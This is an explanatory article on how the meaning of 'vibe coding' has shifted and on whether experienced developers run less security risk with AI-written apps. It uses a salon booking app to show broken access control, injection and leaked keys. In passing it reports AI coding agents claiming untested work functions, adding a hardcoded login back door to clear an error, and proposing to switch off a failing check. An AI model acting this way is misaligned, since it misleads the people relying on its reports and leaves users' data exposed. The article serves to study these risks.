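# Vibe coding: what the term has come to mean, and whether experienced developers run less risk with it than non-developers

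## How software is built with AI and how it becomes insecure

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI system in ordinary language what a program should do, then judging the result by running it rather than reading its code. The term dates from February 2025, and many people now use it more loosely for almost any software made mainly by prompting an AI. A common claim is that people who know the pitfalls of programming can use AI-written code safely, but others cannot. Whether that is true depends on where things go wrong when software is made this way, and whether an experienced developer would look there.

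### A booking app, from prompt to publication

Suppose the owner of a hair salon wants her customers to book online. She needs a web app, a program that people use through a browser. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI had written almost entirely, and more than 96% of them were web apps. The salon owner opens an AI tool and types a request, called a prompt, for a site where customers can sign in, choose a free slot, and see or cancel their appointments.

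The tool combines her prompt with other material, such as earlier messages and any existing project files. The AI model uses all of this, called its context, to draft a plan and then write code. She doesn't specify in her prompt who must not see an appointment, because that seems obvious to her.

The app's front end runs in the customer's browser and produces everything the customer sees, including the calendar, the buttons and the list of appointments. The back end runs on a server, a computer elsewhere that receives and answers requests from browsers. The database stores whatever has to last, in this case a table of customers and a table of bookings with one row for each appointment. When a customer opens the "My bookings" page, the front end sends a request to the back end, which fetches rows from the database and returns them for the front end to display.

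The owner then makes a test booking and gets an error message, which she copies into the tool without understanding it. The model changes some code and the booking goes through. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", also pasted in errors without comment and, when that failed, asked for random changes until the problem went away, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM. Many tools now repeat this process automatically. A coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, feeds error messages and failed tests back into its own context and tries again, so the owner may never see the error.

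The last step is deployment, when she presses a button and the app goes onto a server with a public address. From then on, anyone on the internet can send requests to her back end.

A programmer with the same idea could have stepped in at almost every stage. The prompt could have stated that each customer may see only their own bookings. After each change, the programmer could have read the diff, which shows the lines the agent has added and removed. Professional teams do this routinely through code review, in which a colleague reads each pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code, before accepting it. Many teams also run static analysis, which automatically checks the code for known kinds of flaw without running the program. Before publishing, a programmer could also have signed in as one customer and tried to fetch another's bookings. The salon owner could do some of this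 too. Many tools will show her a diff if she asks, but she cannot read it and can judge only whether the page takes bookings, which it does.

How much a person sees also depends on how much freedom they give the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, sorts AI coding into six levels by what the human still has to approve. At the third level, the agent edits several files at once and the person approves each diff. At the next, the agent runs commands and installs packages, and the person approves the risky ones. Above that, the agent works unattended and the person approves only the finished outcome, which is often a pull request for a professional and the running app for the salon owner. The levels describe how people use a tool, so the same agent can work at several of them, and a programmer who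 approves everything without reading it sees no more than the salon owner while doing so.

### The flaw that a working page hides

Security specialists distinguish two checks that a visitor experiences as one. Login, or authentication, establishes who someone is, and permission, or authorization, determines what that person may see and do. The salon's app has a working login that keeps out anyone without a password, but its problems start once someone has logged in.

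Say a customer signs in and opens an appointment. Her browser sends the server a request for booking number 1042, and the back end turns this into an instruction to the database:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = 1042`

This fetches the right booking, and the page displays it. But any signed-in customer can open the developer tools that come with every major browser, look at the request, change 1042 to 1043 and send it again. The server returns a stranger's name, phone number and appointment. The instruction ought to have been:

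`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = 1042 AND customer_id = 77`

Here 77 is the signed-in customer's number, and the server has to take it from the login because anyone can alter the request. In a cruder version of the same mistake, the server sends every booking to every browser, and the front end hides the ones that belong to other people. Either way, the page shows customers only their own bookings, but the server will send them other people's too. This is broken access control, a missing or faulty check on whether a user may see or do something.

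Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the flaw, because the owner uses the app as she hopes her customers will, and for those customers the two instructions above give identical results. To find it, she would have to think of something that should fail and test that.

The mistake is much older than AI coding. It has ranked first since 2021 in the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical web application security risks that a nonprofit foundation revises every few years. It kept that place in the November 2025 edition, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. Researchers also label flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-maintained catalogue of weaknesses with a category that matches this OWASP entry. Human programmers clearly leave the check out too, so knowing how to code doesn't guarantee that someone will remember it.

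Deng and colleagues found the vibe-coded version on a healthcare provider's live site, which exposed a large volume of customer information in this way. The site was one of 200 published apps they audited, most of which had at least one vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone read, change or control what they should not. It also had an injection vulnerability. In the salon's app, injection could arise from a search box. If the back end puts whatever a visitor types straight into its instruction to the database, a visitor can type database commands instead of a name and get the database to run them. On the healthcare site, the injected text reached the server's own command line, and an attacker could have taken control of the whole back end.

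AI-written code can also expose secret keys. The salon's app sends text-message reminders through an outside company, which recognises the salon by a long string of characters that works like a password. This key belongs on the back end. If the model puts it in the front end, the reminders still go out correctly, but every visitor's browser receives the key with the rest of the page, and anyone who looks can copy it and send messages at the salon's expense. Exposing a key that opens the database would be far worse.

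Static analysis catches some of these flaws much more reliably than others. A tool can recognise an instruction that pastes in a visitor's text, because the danger is visible in the structure of the code. Broken access control is harder to detect. Auth0, which sells login and permission software, calls it a flaw of logic and says a tool can parse the code but lacks the context to determine what the business intended. SecureFlag's *Why Broken Access Control Remains an Enterprise Risk* (2026) also warns that static analysis does not reliably catch it. Both companies profit from concern about such flaws, but the point is easy to confirm on the salon's app. The first instruction above is valid code that would be correct for a public list of events, and it is wrong here only because bookings are private.

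That fact has to come from a person or a tool. An experienced reviewer would be expected to supply it, and AI models increasingly can too. Deng and colleagues found their vulnerabilities with auditing agents and then checked the findings by hand. A non-developer may therefore be able to get that fact from a model, but she would have to know to ask for it or use a tool that checks automatically.

### Command-line agents and app builders

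The salon owner most likely used an app builder, such as Lovable or Replit. These run in the browser and supply everything an app needs, so a user can go from an idea to a public site in one conversation. According to Sacra, a market-research firm, Lovable added a built-in back end in September 2025 that covers hosting, database, file storage and login. Replit's cheaper paid plan costs $20 a month, and *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company wants to attract users without a technical background.

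Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a command-line agent. The user typically works in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and the agent edits files and runs programs on the user's own machine. It doesn't require the user to read code, but it assumes some familiarity with files and commands. The user chooses the database and hosting or lets the agent choose.

The difference matters for security partly because app builders move the permission check to where few beginners would think to look. In many of the apps they produce, the front end queries the hosted database directly, with no custom back end in between. The database then has to do the check, using rules that set which rows each user may read, a feature called row-level security. If the rules are missing or too loose, anyone who sends the right query can read the salon's bookings, possibly without logging in. An official vulnerability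 record from 2025 describes this fault in the databases behind sites made with Lovable.

The fact that an app was built with Lovable or Claude Code is weak evidence of its builder's skill, and even weaker evidence of whether anyone looked at the code. Jha and colleagues divide users roughly by tool, with professionals in editors and terminals and non-programmers on conversational platforms, but the two groups overlap. Lovable can copy a project's code to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, where a developer can inspect and extend it. Replit is now trying to attract designers and support staff who want to change their own company's main product, a job that McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, says has so far been out of reach for anyone outside engineering. In such a case a non-developer prompts the change, and the company decides whether an engineer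 then reads it.

### Who builds this way, and how many

People who build software with AI can be grouped by how well they could review a code change. Non-developers, such as the salon owner, have no programming training or professional coding experience. Novice developers have taken some courses, followed tutorials or finished small projects, but have little experience of software that real people depend on. They can often follow what a piece of code does, but may not notice that a condition is missing. Experienced developers write, maintain or review code for a living. Researchers draw the lines between these groups differently, so a student who counts as a novice in one study might count as a developer in another.

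The best recent numbers on experienced developers come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. More than 30,000 people answered the 2026 edition. Among those who use AI coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, and 66% of AI users work with coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). They mostly generate code in areas they already know (67%), and only 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. These figures don't measure vibe coding in the sense defined at the start, because a developer who reads every line an agent writes would give the same answers as one who reads none.

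The companies' own user counts are larger and vaguer. OpenAI's agent Codex passed 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu. That probably overstates the number of people making software, because CNBC obtained an internal OpenAI count of about the same size that combined users of the company's coding agents and its general office agents.

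App builders' usage figures give the best idea of how many non-developers are building software with AI. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Verna (2026), who runs growth at the company, reports in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that by November users were creating 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and that apps built with Lovable drew more than a billion visits a month. Replit's engineers write of "hundreds of millions of projects" on their platform in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026), but Replit dates from 2016 and its AI agent only from 2024, so many of those projects will have been written by hand.

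Many projects are also not public apps with customers. About 11% of the web apps that Deng and colleagues collected were live on the internet. They collected the apps from code shared openly on GitHub, and owners of small businesses may well publish more often or less often than that.

Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of its builders work in non-technical roles. The company produced the figure itself from builders' descriptions of their own roles, and some of the founders and designers among them may have written code for years. Even so, most people on the platform are probably not professional programmers. Their projects are more like the salon's app than a weekend toy. Lovable lists customer databases, staff-management systems and online shops among the common projects, all of which hold other people's details, and over half of the users it surveyed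 said they were building a business. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin told an audience in September 2026 that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use the product, often because employees had found it for themselves, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*.

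## What "vibe coding" has meant since February 2025

On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, posted on X about not reading his app's code, according to *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (2026), a review of the research. He could have read the code but didn't bother. People have since used "vibe coding" for his situation, for that of the salon owner, who can't read her app's code, and for a good deal of ordinary professional programming.

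### Karpathy's post

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the post onto his blog four days later. In it Karpathy describes an attitude in which you "forget that the code even exists". He is building a web app in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and he dictates his requests and barely touches the keyboard. He asks the model to halve the padding on a sidebar because he is too lazy to find the line himself. He always clicks "Accept All" and no longer reads the diffs. The code grows beyond what he usually understands, and he would "have to really read through it for a while" to catch up.

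Karpathy thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and said it wasn't really coding. The behaviour his post describes is not looking at the code, and his circumstances were rather forgiving, since he was an expert who could have gone back and read everything, and he expected to throw the results away. The salon owner doesn't look at the code either, but has neither safeguard. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the term refers only to the behaviour or also implies something about who is doing it.

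### March 2025: Fortune's version and Willison's objection

Merriam-Webster listed "vibe coding" among its slang and trending terms in March. On March 26, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says ‘vibe coding’ lets 10 engineers do the work of 100* (Fore, 2025) described it as a way for people who can't code to make apps and websites from prompts. Fore tried it with Bolt, a browser-based app builder, asking for a more modern McDonald's website and a fitness tracker, and admitted that most of the website's source code was unfamiliar.

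The article then cites Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. He told CNBC that ten vibe coders could do work that might once have taken 50 or 100 engineers, and had also reported that a quarter of the firm's current start-ups had used AI to write 95% of their code. Tan had in mind engineers whom Meta or Google wouldn't hire, so people who can program. The 95% figure counts lines AI wrote, so it would include a founder who had checked every one. Less than eight weeks after Karpathy's post, the article used his phrase both for a journalist who couldn't read the code and for engineers who may well have read theirs.

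Willison had objected a week earlier, on 19 March. His *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) defines vibe coding as building software with a large language model, the kind of AI behind these tools, "without reviewing the code it writes". If a programmer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison calls that software development, even if the model wrote every line. His rule for serious projects is to commit only code he could explain.

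He worried that the looser usage would dilute the term and give people a false idea of what careful AI-assisted programming can achieve. But he didn't want the phrase to become an insult. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments and recommended the practice to experienced developers as the best way to learn what the models can and cannot do.

Willison also advised people to vibe code only low-stakes projects, to take care with keys, private data and any service that charges by use, and to ask someone more experienced before sharing anything that other people might use. He wrote this advice for beginners, assuming that experienced engineers would find it obvious. That assumption is a version of the common claim that experienced developers run less risk, and he offered no evidence for it.

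### The dictionaries

Two British dictionaries defined the phrase differently that autumn. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) emphasized what a program should do rather than the details of its code, which is close to Willison's version. Collins, which made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year in November, defined it as using artificial intelligence, prompted by natural language, "to assist with the writing of computer code", according to CNN's *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year* (Kolirin, 2025).

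The Collins definition doesn't specify whether anyone reads the resulting code, and "assist" suggests that a person may still be writing much of it. It therefore covers a professional who asks a model for one function and checks each line. But the publicity was mostly about non-professionals. Alex Beecroft, the managing director of Collins, spoke of AI making coding more accessible. A BBC report, which Ammon News (2025) reprinted as *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary*, explained the term to readers who had never learnt to code, using a weekly meal planner as its example.

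Collins draws its list from a corpus of 24 billion words from the media and other sources, so the list is decent evidence of how people were using the phrase by then, but not of what Karpathy had meant. Other professionals were also stretching the term beyond throwaway weekend projects. Kim and Yegge (2025) promise in the subtitle of *Vibe Coding*, which has a foreword by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to teach readers to build "production-grade software".

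### A separate name for the professional version

By October 2025, Willison had more or less given up on rescuing the term's reputation. In *Vibe engineering* (2025), he accepts that vibe coding now means the "fast, loose and irresponsible" way of building with AI, the association he had hoped to prevent in March. This left no name for the work of professionals who used AI heavily but took responsibility for the result, so he proposed "vibe engineering", admitting that it was probably a stupid name.

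The essay's account of the work is more useful than the label. Automated tests let an agent check whether a change has broken anything that worked before. Willison warns that without them, an agent may report that something works when it hasn't tested it, or break an unrelated feature without anyone noticing. A written plan can be corrected before any code exists, and good records of past changes make mistakes easy to undo. He also expects the developer to be skilled at reviewing code and testing unusual cases by hand. He thought almost all of this was already characteristic of senior engineers.

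Karpathy's own use of the term shifted in two ways. In December 2025, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he kept the idea of forgetting that the code exists but described vibe coding as "something anyone can do", no longer reserved for trained professionals. On 4 February 2026, in a post that the blog gu-log reprints in *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), he distinguished the professional version from vibe coding. He recalled that a year earlier models were weak enough that people mostly vibe coded for fun, on demos and explorations. Now professionals were increasingly working through agents by default, with "more oversight and scrutiny".

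Karpathy's favourite name for this was "agentic engineering". He chose "agentic" because, he said, developers 99% of the time direct and oversee agents instead of writing the code themselves, and "engineering" to stress that the work takes expertise, which people can learn and improve. He presented the name as his current preference among many suggestions, although Gutowska (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, an explainer for IBM, credits him with coining it. Willison noted later that month that it seemed to be winning out over his own term.

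The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, welcomed the term "agentic engineering" on the day Karpathy posted. He complained that "vibe coding" had become a "suitcase term", used for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow under human oversight. For him, the defining characteristic of vibe coding is that the user doesn't review the code. He thought "vibe engineering" sounded too casual, and imagined an executive's reaction to hearing that someone had vibe engineered the payment system. In agentic engineering as he describes it, the developer writes a plan first, gives the agent well-defined tasks, tests relentlessly, and reviews the code as strictly as a colleague's. Osmani, who wrote a book called *Beyond Vibe Coding*, says that using one term for both practices is causing "real damage", but he doesn't describe a case in which the confusion itself hurt anyone.

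Gutowska defines vibe coding less strictly, as the free-form practice of prompting AI tools to generate code, with oversight that is "often limited". A developer who looks over some of the code would be vibe coding by her definition but not by Osmani's.

In May 2026 Martin Fowler, a long-established writer on software design, restated the strict definition in *Vibe Coding* (2026). He defines the term as building an application by prompting a model, trying out the result and asking for changes, without looking at any of the code. He adds that people with no knowledge of programming can do this. Some professionals also let a model write all the code, but they review it and care about its structure, and he calls this agentic programming. Fowler concedes that many people now say "vibe coding" for both, which he calls semantic diffusion, meaning that a term's sense blurs as it spreads. That same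 month Willison reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that the two were converging in his own work.

### How people used it in 2026

The term's meaning still varies in later uses. In April 2026 the journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote, in a post he has since deleted but Willison preserved, that he didn't want to vibecode. He wanted professionally managed software companies to use AI to make better products and sell them to him. In this usage, vibe coding means customers making software for themselves, and doesn't include professionals' use of AI.

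Rick Brewster, who has worked on the image editor Paint.NET for over 20 years, used the phrase differently in a statement that Willison quoted in early September. Claude had written 180,000 lines of code so that Paint.NET could run on WINE, software for using Windows programs on other systems. The rest of Paint.NET is about 700,000 lines. Brewster wrote none of the new code and read only part of it before shipping it. He called most of it "vibe coded" and explained that he hadn't thoroughly reviewed it because there was far too much. However, he had watched the agent closely enough to notice that it was mishandling memory resources, and he had pushed back on some bad design decisions.

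Willison still uses the phrase for small, low-stakes things. In November he counted 244 vibe-coded tools in his collection, and that autumn he was also vibe coding computer games. He returned to a larger vibe-coded project too, an engine for running a kind of low-level program, which he said he wouldn't trust at all. Also in November, Jha and colleagues, writing for security researchers, noted that the term had broadened since Karpathy coined it and used the broader meaning in their survey.

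### Three senses

In the strict sense, vibe coding means judging AI-written software only by running it, whatever the builder's skill. Karpathy's first post describes this practice, and Willison, Osmani and Fowler define the term this way. The salon owner is vibe coding in this sense, and so is a senior engineer who accepts all the AI's code without reading it.

In the broad sense, vibe coding means making software mainly through prompts in ordinary language, including work that someone plans, reviews and tests. Kim and Yegge use the term this way when they apply it to production-grade software, and Jha and colleagues also use it in the broad sense. The Collins definition is broader still, because it requires only that AI assist.

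In the non-programmer sense, vibe coding is the use of AI by people who cannot code to make software. Fortune's summary, the BBC's explanation and Yglesias's remark all use the term this way. The practice is usually the same as in the strict sense, because people who can't code generally don't read the code AI writes for them, but this sense excludes experts by definition.

Literature reviews find an even wider spread of meanings. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) identifies six in 239 academic and practitioner sources. Some sources treat vibe coding as a technique in which the person only writes prompts and evaluates what the program does. Many describe a culture or way of working that relies on feel and intuition, with little planning. Smaller groups use the term for supervised work with agents, AI assistance in general, programming by people without training, or the use of editors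 built around AI.

### Should the strict sense survive?

Fowler wants to keep the two practices apart because they are different to use and have different consequences. He thinks software that nobody has read is best used only by its author or a close group who understand and accept the risks, while code with more users and higher stakes needs someone to look at it. Using one word for both makes that advice hard to give and may also mislead beginners, which seems to be part of what troubled Willison. A beginner who hears that professionals vibe code their products could reasonably conclude that professionals click "Accept All".

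On the other hand, *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of social media posts and interviews with people who vibe code, remarks that originators don't get the final say over new terms. Its sources disagree about what vibe coding means. One LinkedIn user means any generation of code from natural language, and another practitioner means not caring what the code looks like. Even Karpathy, who coined the term, has since described vibe coding as something for everyone.

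Another weakness of the strict sense, which has grown as agents improve, is that it treats reading code as all or nothing. Brewster, for example, read some of the code. A developer with 180,000 new lines might read only the parts that handle passwords and payments, have a second agent audit the rest, and run thousands of automated tests. This work falls outside Fowler's definition, because the developer has looked at some code, and outside any description of agentic engineering that requires a person to review everything.

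The broad sense avoids that boundary by including nearly everyone. This is reasonable for Jha and colleagues, because some of the threats they survey, such as an agent running harmful commands on the developer's own machine, can do damage before anyone reads the code. The broad sense is much less useful for comparing builders. Two-thirds of the AI users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey work with coding agents, so a warning about vibe coding in this sense is close to a warning about programming. The strict sense is better for finding out whether experience lowers the risk. It describes what a builder does and leaves open what the builder knows, and the claim about experience is about how the two are related.

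### How researchers decide what counts

Vibe coding in the strict sense is hard to measure because reading code leaves almost no trace. A code repository, which stores a project and its history, records who saved each change and may record that a colleague approved it, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the change or even looked at it. Researchers therefore measure something related instead.

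Deng and colleagues selected applications by how much of each an AI had written. They searched GitHub for files and labels that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind, which gave them 74,800 repositories. Removing tiny, enormous and barely documented projects, along with tutorials and similar repositories, left 38,078. From these they kept the 9,041 applications in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved batch of changes) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. They chose 90% after inspecting projects above and below that cutoff. Projects below it still contained substantial logic that people had written, and a higher cutoff would have excluded projects in which the human had only edited the documentation or updated outside packages.

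This rule is a careful way to identify who wrote the code, but it can both overcount and undercount vibe coding in the strict sense. A developer who reads every line and tells the agent what to fix leaves the same record as one who reads nothing, because the agent writes the fixes too. The rule also counts a commit without an AI label as human, so it can miss someone who copies unread code from a chatbot into a project. The filters remove many of the small, undocumented weekend projects that Karpathy was writing about. That suits a study of software people might use, but it means most of the collection doesn't fit the phrase's original meaning.

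*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts a coding session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer went on to commit. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents and records who wrote each line. On that measure, 41.1% of sessions were vibe coding, and the share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

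The rule can't establish that developers are becoming more careless. Agentic engineering as Karpathy describes it, in which people don't write the code directly 99% of the time, would produce much the same sessions. Careful developers may have stopped typing code themselves as the agents got better.

The transcripts give some support to this. Baumann and colleagues also had an AI model classify how users behaved. The most common type in vibe coding sessions, at 36.7%, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and carefully corrects the agent's output. That sounds very different from "Accept All", but it doesn't prove that these users were reading code, since someone can be just as fussy about the look of a page. Developers also kept more of what the agent wrote when vibe coding (65.0%, against 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves). Baumann and colleagues say this could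 mean better output or less scrutiny.

For *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided into non-developers, novices and professionals. The survey usefully covers people of every skill level, but like all surveys it relies on what they say they do. The professionals reported checking the AI's output more consistently than the others, so some of them may not be vibe coding in the strict sense.

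A third approach defines vibe coding by how the person and the AI interact. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, describe a rapid exchange in which the programmer asks for outcomes and takes in the AI's comments, code and actions as a whole, in a continuous vibe check. They say vibe coding still takes a lot of expertise, including critical evaluation of the code when something feels wrong. *Good Vibrations?* similarly defines it by interaction with the AI, co-creation, flow and trust. These definitions describe the experience well, but they are hard to apply to a finished app, and they include people who read the code whenever they get suspicious.

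### One booking app under four definitions

Suppose the salon owner hires an experienced developer instead of building the booking app herself. The developer uses Claude Code and types no code, but she reads every diff, spots the missing permission check and has the agent add it.

This application is vibe-coded under the 90% rule and in the broad sense. It isn't vibe-coded in the strict sense, because she read the code, or in the non-programmer sense, because she can program. The table compares her with the salon owner and with a developer who works less carefully.

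| Who builds the app, and how | Strict sense | Broad sense | Non-programmer sense | 90% authorship rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The salon owner uses an app builder and reads nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer has an agent write everything and reads every diff | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A developer writes a small first version by hand, then accepts whatever the agent adds | Yes, for the agent's part | Yes | No | No |

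The last developer's app could easily be the most dangerous of the three if it handles more sensitive data, but the authorship rule excludes it because a person made the first commit.

This distinction matters for any headline figure. Deng and colleagues report that 91.0% of the deployed apps they audited had at least one vulnerability, but that is a rate for software that AI wrote, and the rate for software that nobody read could be higher or lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 AI-written apps went unread and 95% of those have a flaw, while builders reviewed the other 40 and half of those have one. An audit of all 100 apps would find a rate of 77%, and an audit of only the unread apps would find 95%. Both would be correct, but a reader who took 77% as the risk of not reading the code would underestimate it. If careful review made no difference, the two figures would be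 the same, so the gap between them matters to anyone asking how much review helps.

Using the term to mean coding by non-programmers causes a different problem. If a study compares "vibe coders" who can't program with professionals who review their agents' work, the groups differ in both programming knowledge and code review, and either could explain a lower rate of flaws among the professionals. Separating the two effects would require studying experienced developers who don't read the code, or non-developers who have someone read it for them.

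## Why expertise should lower the risk, and why it may not

Programming knowledge and code review are separate safeguards, though people who claim that experts run less risk usually treat them as one. An experienced developer might build a safer booking app than the salon owner because the developer can ask for the right protections, notice what is missing, choose a safe setup, and judge when the app shouldn't be released. Of these, only noticing what is missing depends on reading the code, and only partly.

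### Four abilities

The salon owner never asked for a permission check, though an experienced developer might have done so in the first prompt. Asking for one requires knowing what can go wrong, but not reading code. Such requests could matter a great deal, because Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found to security rules that a safe app needs but the user's request didn't spell out.

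Sounding like an expert isn't enough, though. Deng and colleagues had agents redo 70 of the tasks that had led to a vulnerability. With a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the result should be "ready for production", which takes no expertise, cut this to 11.0%. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement. But none of the prompts named the missing protection, so the experiment is weak evidence about developers who ask for the permission check outright. A better test would have experienced developers and non-developers write prompts for the same app, run them through the same agent, and count the flaws before anyone corrects the result. Equal counts would mean that knowing what to ask for makes little difference.

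Reading the code helps people notice what is missing. In one app, the login code contained a note to add password checking later, and in the meantime it signed in anyone who gave a registered email address. A reader would have seen the note, but anyone who tried a wrong password would also have found the flaw. In another app, the agent had worked around a login error by adding a back door, with its username and password written in the code. Nobody would find that by using the pages, only by reading the code or running a tool that inspects it.

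Even developers who read the code can miss its errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines that check whether something is true while a program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Judging assertions is a different task from finding security flaws, so the 49% figure isn't an estimate of how many vulnerabilities an expert would catch. Researchers could estimate that by planting known vulnerabilities in AI-written apps and counting how many experienced developers and non-developers find, with only some of the experienced developers allowed to see the code.

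Choosing a safe setup means deciding where the app runs, which service handles logins, where the secret keys go, and what the agent may access. Deng and colleagues attribute 6.1% of the vulnerabilities they studied to steps like these that the agent left to the user. In one project, the agent saved copies of the database among the project's files, and the user then uploaded them, including email addresses, to a public GitHub repository. Experienced developers routinely exclude such files, which doesn't require reading the app's code. But they can be careless about setup too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers who review code carefully still approve the agent's commands with little scrutiny. An app-building platform with good default settings could also make most of these choices for everyone. If setup mistakes became equally rare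 among experts and beginners on the same platform, experts would no longer have this advantage.

The last ability is restraint. Aytas (2026), in *Vibe Coder vs Software Engineer*, argues that vibe coders measure the time to a first working version, while engineers measure the time until a change is safe to merge, meaning that colleagues can review it, someone can undo it, and its author can explain it. Restraint requires some idea of how much remains unchecked, though not the ability to read code. The salon owner may understand better than any programmer what a leaked appointment could mean for a customer, but she has no way to estimate how likely a leak is. Audits of published apps can't measure restraint, because they leave out the apps that people sensibly kept private. Researchers would have to follow projects from the first prompt and record which ones their builders abandon or keep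 private.

An experienced developer who stops reading code therefore keeps a good part of the advantage, and the salon owner could gain some of it from a checklist or a stricter tool. The rest of the gap depends on how often the developer still reads the code and how much they catch when they do.

### Willison stops reading every line

On 6 May 2026, Willison reported that vibe coding and responsible professional work were merging in his own practice, which he called "quite upsetting". He had realized this while recording a podcast.

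He still thought it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people, because their information is at stake, whereas a bug in a personal tool hurts only its builder. In his professional work, he was relying on 25 years of experience to build better software, not just to build it faster.

The agents had become more reliable, however, and he no longer reviewed every line, even in production software. His example was an endpoint (an address on a server that answers requests from other programs) that runs a database query and returns the results. He was sure Claude Code would get that right, and he would have it add automated tests and documentation. But he felt guilty about using code in production that he hadn't read.

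He drew some comfort from his time as an engineering manager. If another team had given his team a service for resizing images, he would have looked at the documentation, resized some images and started building on it, reading the code only if something went wrong. He was beginning to treat agents as the same kind of "semi-black box".

This still made him uncomfortable because, unlike people, Claude Code can't take responsibility for its mistakes. A team has a reputation to protect, which gives its colleagues a reason to trust it. Claude Code has no professional reputation, although it had repeatedly done simple things correctly and in the style he liked. He saw an element of the "normalization of deviance" in his own behaviour, because each time a model writes correct code without close supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

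Willison had two other worries. A hundred commits, a good readme and thorough tests used to suggest that someone had taken care over a project. He could now produce all of them in half an hour, and even in his own work he couldn't tell such a project from one made with care. He had come to value evidence that somebody had used the software, ideally every day for a couple of weeks. He also asked what else breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000, since people had designed the whole process of making software around the smaller number. He still saw value in expertise. He called the tools amplifiers of existing experience and thought most people would find his conversations with agents incomprehensible ("moon language").

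The comparison with another team works well for image resizing, because a faulty resizer produces visibly bad images. It works less well for Willison's own example, an endpoint that runs a query and returns the results. The same kind of component exposed the salon's bookings. Such an endpoint can run its query correctly, pass its tests and still return data to people who shouldn't see it, and its builder wouldn't notice this in two weeks of daily use. Another team's service has also usually had reviewers and earlier users, whereas nobody may have looked at an agent's new code.

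The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan, who used it for organizations that get away with relaxing their safety rules until the relaxed rules become normal. It is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison (2025) had discussed it the previous December, when he recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that let AI systems act with less and less human oversight because it worked last time. Rehberger warned that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Developers can make the same mistake about a missing permission check, because it causes no trouble until someone exploits it, and each day without trouble can seem like a good reason not to read the code.

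Trusting a tool more as it improves can also be sensible. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved more AI-written changes and commented less as they gained experience with them, but couldn't rule out that the code had improved. Willison's habits would be reasonable if experts' checking and the agents' error rate fell together, but his worry would be justified if checking fell faster.

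### Automation bias

Long before AI wrote software, researchers who studied pilots were worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking carefully at the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI in hiring, uses a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a developer overlooks a missing permission check because all the agent's tests passed. In a commission error, a person follows the system's bad advice, as when a developer accepts the agent's proposal to switch off a check that is causing trouble.

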